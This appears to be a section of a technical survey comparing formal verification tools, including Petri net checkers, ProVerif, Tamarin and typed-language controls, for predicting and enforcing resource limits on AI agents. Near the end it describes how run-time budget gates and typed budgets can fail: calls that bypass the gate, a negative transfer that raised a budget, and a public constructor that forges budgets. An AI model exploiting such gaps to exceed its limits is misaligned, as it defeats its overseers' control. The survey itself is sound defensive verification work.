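**Petri net checkers** have the best public record, because the Model Checking Contest tests them every year. Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, report on six tools and 1,953 nets. Each run had 16 GB of memory and 30 or 60 minutes. The largest of the new nets had 130,004 places. These are the reachability answers that counted toward each tool's reliability:

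| Tool | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tapaal | 59,190 | 0 |
| ITS-Tools | 58,293 | 2 |
| SMPT | 55,622 | 0 |
| TY | 12,374 | 98 |

Tapaal also gave 916 answers that no other tool found. TY, a new tool that its developer built with generative AI, got about 0.8% of its answers wrong. That is good for a first entry, but one of those errors could be a missed harm, so a verdict from any such tool needs a certificate or an independent check.

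Unlike risk analysis, the contest uses nets with finitely many markings and asks random questions, many of which are easy. Amat and Dal Zilio report that in the 2022 contest, Tapaal, ITS-Tools and SMPT all solved 41,006 of the 50,187 reachability questions that at least one of them solved, so the choice of tool mattered for the other 18%.

SMPT's strategy in the contest resembles the working order above. It first spends up to two minutes on random runs, which quickly find reachable targets, and on the state equation, which quickly rules others out. It then starts the slower methods. The option `--reachability leak` makes SMPT check whether any reachable marking has a token in the place "leak".

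Tapaal is the natural choice for harms of absence because it accepts inhibitor arcs, according to *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (2025), which describes a recent extension of the tool. The bank's condition "only if no checks remain" can therefore be written directly into the model.

**Provers for unbounded nets** are needed less often. Dixon and Lazić's *KReach* (2020) implements a complete procedure for exact reachability, so in theory it always finds the answer, but in practice it may take too long. KReach timed out on every benchmark in *Directed Reachability for Infinite-State Systems* (2020).

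That paper introduces FastForward, which searches forward and uses the state equation to estimate how far each marking is from the target. It was the only tool in the comparison to solve all 61 coverability problems within ten minutes each, on nets with up to 27,370 transitions. All 61 targets were reachable, so this is evidence that FastForward finds harms but not that it rules them out. It can also weight each transition and find the run with the smallest total weight. If the weights are prices, the agent starts with ample money, and there are no refunds or income, that total is the threshold budget.

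FastForward first computes the set closure of the net, called "sign analysis", and deletes every place outside it. On average, this removed about half of the places and 40% of the transitions. Running the closure first is therefore useful even for an analyst who already knows they will need an exact search.

Small nets can still be hard. *Property Directed Reachability for Generalized Petri Nets* (2022), by SMPT's developers, includes five nets with fewer than ten places or transitions each, built to defeat existing methods. In every one the target is unreachable. These are the times in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

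| Net | SMPT | ITS-Tools | LoLA | Tapaal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 0.75 | over the limit | over the limit | over the limit |
| PGCD | 0.11 | 139.08 | over the limit | over the limit |
| CryptoMiner | 0.19 | 5.92 | over the limit | 0.18 |
| Parity | 0.40 | 3.36 | 0.01 | 4.16 |
| Process | 83.39 | over the limit | 0.03 | 0.18 |

KReach and FastForward solved none of the nets. SMPT's developers chose the nets, which favours SMPT, but it was still almost 3,000 times slower than LoLA on the last one. An analyst studying a harm that is hard to analyse should run two or three tools side by side. Tool availability also changes. LoLA won categories of the contest for years but was not among the six tools in 2026.

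Showing that a failure can't happen usually takes longer than finding one. *Deciding Serializability in Network Systems* (2026) uses SMPT to check whether programs that handle many requests at once could give a result that is impossible when they handle one request at a time. For a network monitor, the whole check took 7.0 seconds on a faulty version and 12.3 seconds on a correct one. For a firewall, it took 8.3 and 252.8 seconds. For a banking program, the check found the fault in 74.5 seconds but ran out of time on the correct version. According to the paper, SMPT can also fail to find a proof that exists.

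**Numeric planners** suit models with many similar objects, such as 50 accounts at 20 providers, because one PDDL action covers every combination. Money is a number that actions increase or decrease. Planners are good at finding a cheap route to a harm, but when no route exists they may search forever, and few produce a certificate that a reviewer could check.

**Maude** is a language for rewriting rules, and its notation is close to the linear-logic formulas. The export becomes `rl [export] : approval login => login data .`, which removes what is on the left and adds what is on the right. Its `search` command explores every reachable state, nearest first. Celf and Ceptre also run linear-logic rules, but they follow only one choice at each step. Ceptre is meant for prototyping games and stories. Either can help an analyst notice a silly rule, but even a hundred runs without a leak don't rule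 out a leak in the next run.

### The same choice in security protocols

Protocol analysts have long worked with both kinds of fact. Their two best-known tools, ProVerif and Tamarin, search for attacks in which an intruder can start any number of sessions.

ProVerif translates a protocol into Horn clauses, in which every fact can be reused. As Blanchet proved, this can add false attacks but can't hide real ones. For example, if a manager sends one approval over a private channel and two programs are waiting for it, only one program receives it in reality, but both proceed in ProVerif's clauses.

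When ProVerif finds such a derivation, it tries to rebuild it as an actual run. If it succeeds, the attack is real. Otherwise, ProVerif reports that it can't prove the property, and the user has neither a proof nor an attack, like an analyst whose replay has failed.

ProVerif's developers and other researchers have since added ways to remove false attacks. A user can state something that holds in every real run, for example that at most one program receives each approval, and ProVerif then discards derivations that contradict it. A front end called GSVerif automatically generates many such statements for counters, memory cells and private channels. ProVerif proves some of these statements but assumes others without proof, and a false one can hide a real attack. The extensions therefore make the original model more precise but less safe, much as relying on a price does for a counting model.

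Tamarin has both kinds of fact from the start. Ordinary facts disappear when a rule uses them, and an exclamation mark makes a fact persistent:

```
rule Export:
  [ Approval(), !Login() ] --> [ !Data() ]
```

A rule with nothing on the left can supply the starting resources, but Tamarin can apply any rule any number of times. The analyst therefore has to add a restriction that this rule fires only once. Without it, the model would appear to count resources but give the same results as set closure.

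The extra precision takes users more time. The general problem is undecidable with unlimited sessions, so neither tool is certain to stop. ProVerif usually needs less help, while Tamarin users more often have to write auxiliary lemmas or choose the order of proof steps, either by hand or by writing a script. Tamarin is also awkward for budgets, since renting a server would take six separate money facts and a budget of 1,000 units would take 1,000.

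Most agent models don't need unlimited sessions or cryptography, so a Petri net checker is usually the better exact tool. Tamarin makes sense when the harm depends on how agents prove their identity or pass on credentials. Many protocol analysts try the reusable model first and add state only where that model produces false attacks, and the same order applies to agent analysis.

### Tools made for AI agents

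Tools for agents either predict what an agent could reach or enforce a limit while it runs. The two jobs depend on each other. The prediction "unreachable with at most 10 units" holds only if something stops the agent from getting an eleventh unit, and a limit is hard to choose without predicting what it would prevent.

The largest prediction effort is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). A post for the programme, on the site of the research lab Ink & Switch, explains its use of stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. In these nets, a token can carry data, transitions fire after random delays, and quantities such as temperature change continuously. Researchers at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR developed them in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. The company HASH has built Petrinaut, an open-source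 editor and simulator for them.

In one of the post's examples, the harm comes from a resource running out. A supplier refills a customer's gas tank whenever the customer has drawn 8 units since the last order. Gas also boils off, which the rule doesn't count. If enough boils off, the tank is empty before the customer has drawn 8 units, no order goes out, and the production line stops for good. An ordinary Petri net is enough to find this failure.

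The extra features let the analyst estimate how likely a failure is, but they rule out the exhaustive check, which needs a finite number of states. The post calls formal guarantees for nets with continuous quantities an open research problem. Its examples are gas deliveries, trucks and a chip factory, so it has no results yet on which states an AI agent could reach.

The simplest way to enforce resource limits is to put a gate in front of the agent's tools. The gate keeps the current marking of a Petri net, lets a tool call through only if its transition can fire, and then updates the marking. The agent is then limited by the same net that the analyst checked. The gate works only if every call passes through it and the amounts it deducts match what the calls actually use. Ye and Tan's contracts also enforce budgets at run time, and Zhu and Wang's system limits what an agent may hold. The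 enforcing code itself needs testing, since a negative transfer increased an agent's budget in *Concordat*.

Typed languages allow some checks before a program runs. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent writes its actions as a program in Haskell, whose types record which effects a program can have. The system, ELBA, runs the program only if its type matches the policy, and otherwise returns the error to the model for another try. In one example, an agent may write only bibliography entries that came from a trusted database. The type for these entries has a hidden constructor, so the agent can't make one up. An agent can start other agents only under the same policy or a stricter one.

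ELBA completed more tasks than CaMeL, an earlier defence, on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. Zhou and colleagues list resource bounds among the properties that types could enforce, but their three case studies cover data origin, file access and information flow. Their claim is therefore still untested for budgets.

Two proposals apply linear types to budgets. A value with a linear type must be used exactly once, like an assumption in linear logic. Roberg, in *Linear Types for Agent Safety*, writes that an agent with a budget of 5,000 compute units "mathematically cannot" exceed it. The post includes no implementation or test. A type can stop a program from using its access token twice, but it can't make a provider refuse a copy of the same string. Some party still has to count uses, as the ratifiers do for single-use credentials.

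The Delegation Risk Framework's *Linear Logic & Type Systems* goes further and gives sample code in Rust, but the code doesn't work as its comments describe. Any part of the program that can use the budget type can also create a budget of any size, because the constructor is public. The program compares the price with the balance at run time. Rust also lets a program silently drop an unused budget, although the comments describe this as a compile error. The public constructor is the serious flaw, and hiding it, as ELBA does, would fix it. According to the page itself, compile-time checks don't cover budgets that the system allocates at run time.

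Petri net checkers have produced tens of thousands of verified answers, but none about agents. ELBA and the system by Zhu and Wang have passed tests on agent tasks or recorded event sequences, but no test has shown that they prevent harm in real use. Typed budgets have only been sketched. For now, a team that needs a spending limit should have the bank or provider enforce it, outside any code the agent can change.

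### Signs of a bad run

A model can be wrong while every tool works perfectly. These results should make an analyst suspicious:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every harm is reachable | money comes from an unlimited source, or the starting rule fires repeatedly | look for a loop that adds a resource and uses nothing up |
| No harm is reachable | a missing rule, a misspelt name, or a reusable item that the model consumes | multiply the starting resources and run again |
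| The net reaches a harm of presence that the closure doesn't | the two models have different rules | compare them line by line |
| A transition never fires | one of its inputs has no source | check whether that is true of the real system |
| The list of markings keeps growing | a free loop, such as a full refund | cap the places where extra tokens make no difference |
| Two tools disagree | a bug or a conversion error | replay the run, or check the certificate |

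Multiplying the resources is a strong test because its result is known in advance. With enough copies of everything, the net must reach every harm of presence in the closure. If the leak is still unreachable when the office agent has 1,000 units of money, the model has an error. A common error is a misspelled name. Soufflé treats "account" and "acount" as different items without warning, so one missing letter can make a leak unreachable.

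A verdict that flips when one figure changes slightly may be correct, but nobody should rely on it alone. The analyst can change each figure in turn by as much as it could plausibly be wrong, and list the ones that flip the verdict. The analyst should then verify those figures with the provider or replace them with enforced limits.
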